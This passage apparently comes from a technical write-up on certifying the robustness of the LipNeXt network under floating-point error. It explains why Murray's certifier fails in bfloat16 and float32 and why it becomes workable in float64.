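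Murray's condition cannot certify LipNeXt in bfloat16. His certifier rejects any layer in which n·u, the number of inputs times the unit roundoff, reaches 1. In bfloat16 this happens at 256 inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have at least 1,024. Many processors add up low-precision products in float32, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work. His theory would also need extra terms for LipNeXt's final pooling step, which squares numbers and takes a root.

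Switching to float32 would not be enough with the present error limits. For 64 orthogonal layers of width 2,048 and a CIFAR-10 image, the two allowances total about 27 in float32, more than a hundred times the margin that the usual radius requires. In float64 they total about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible. A developer could therefore convert the trained weights to float64, check their norms and run the network in that format. The certificates would then cover the float64 program but not a faster bfloat16 version of the same network.
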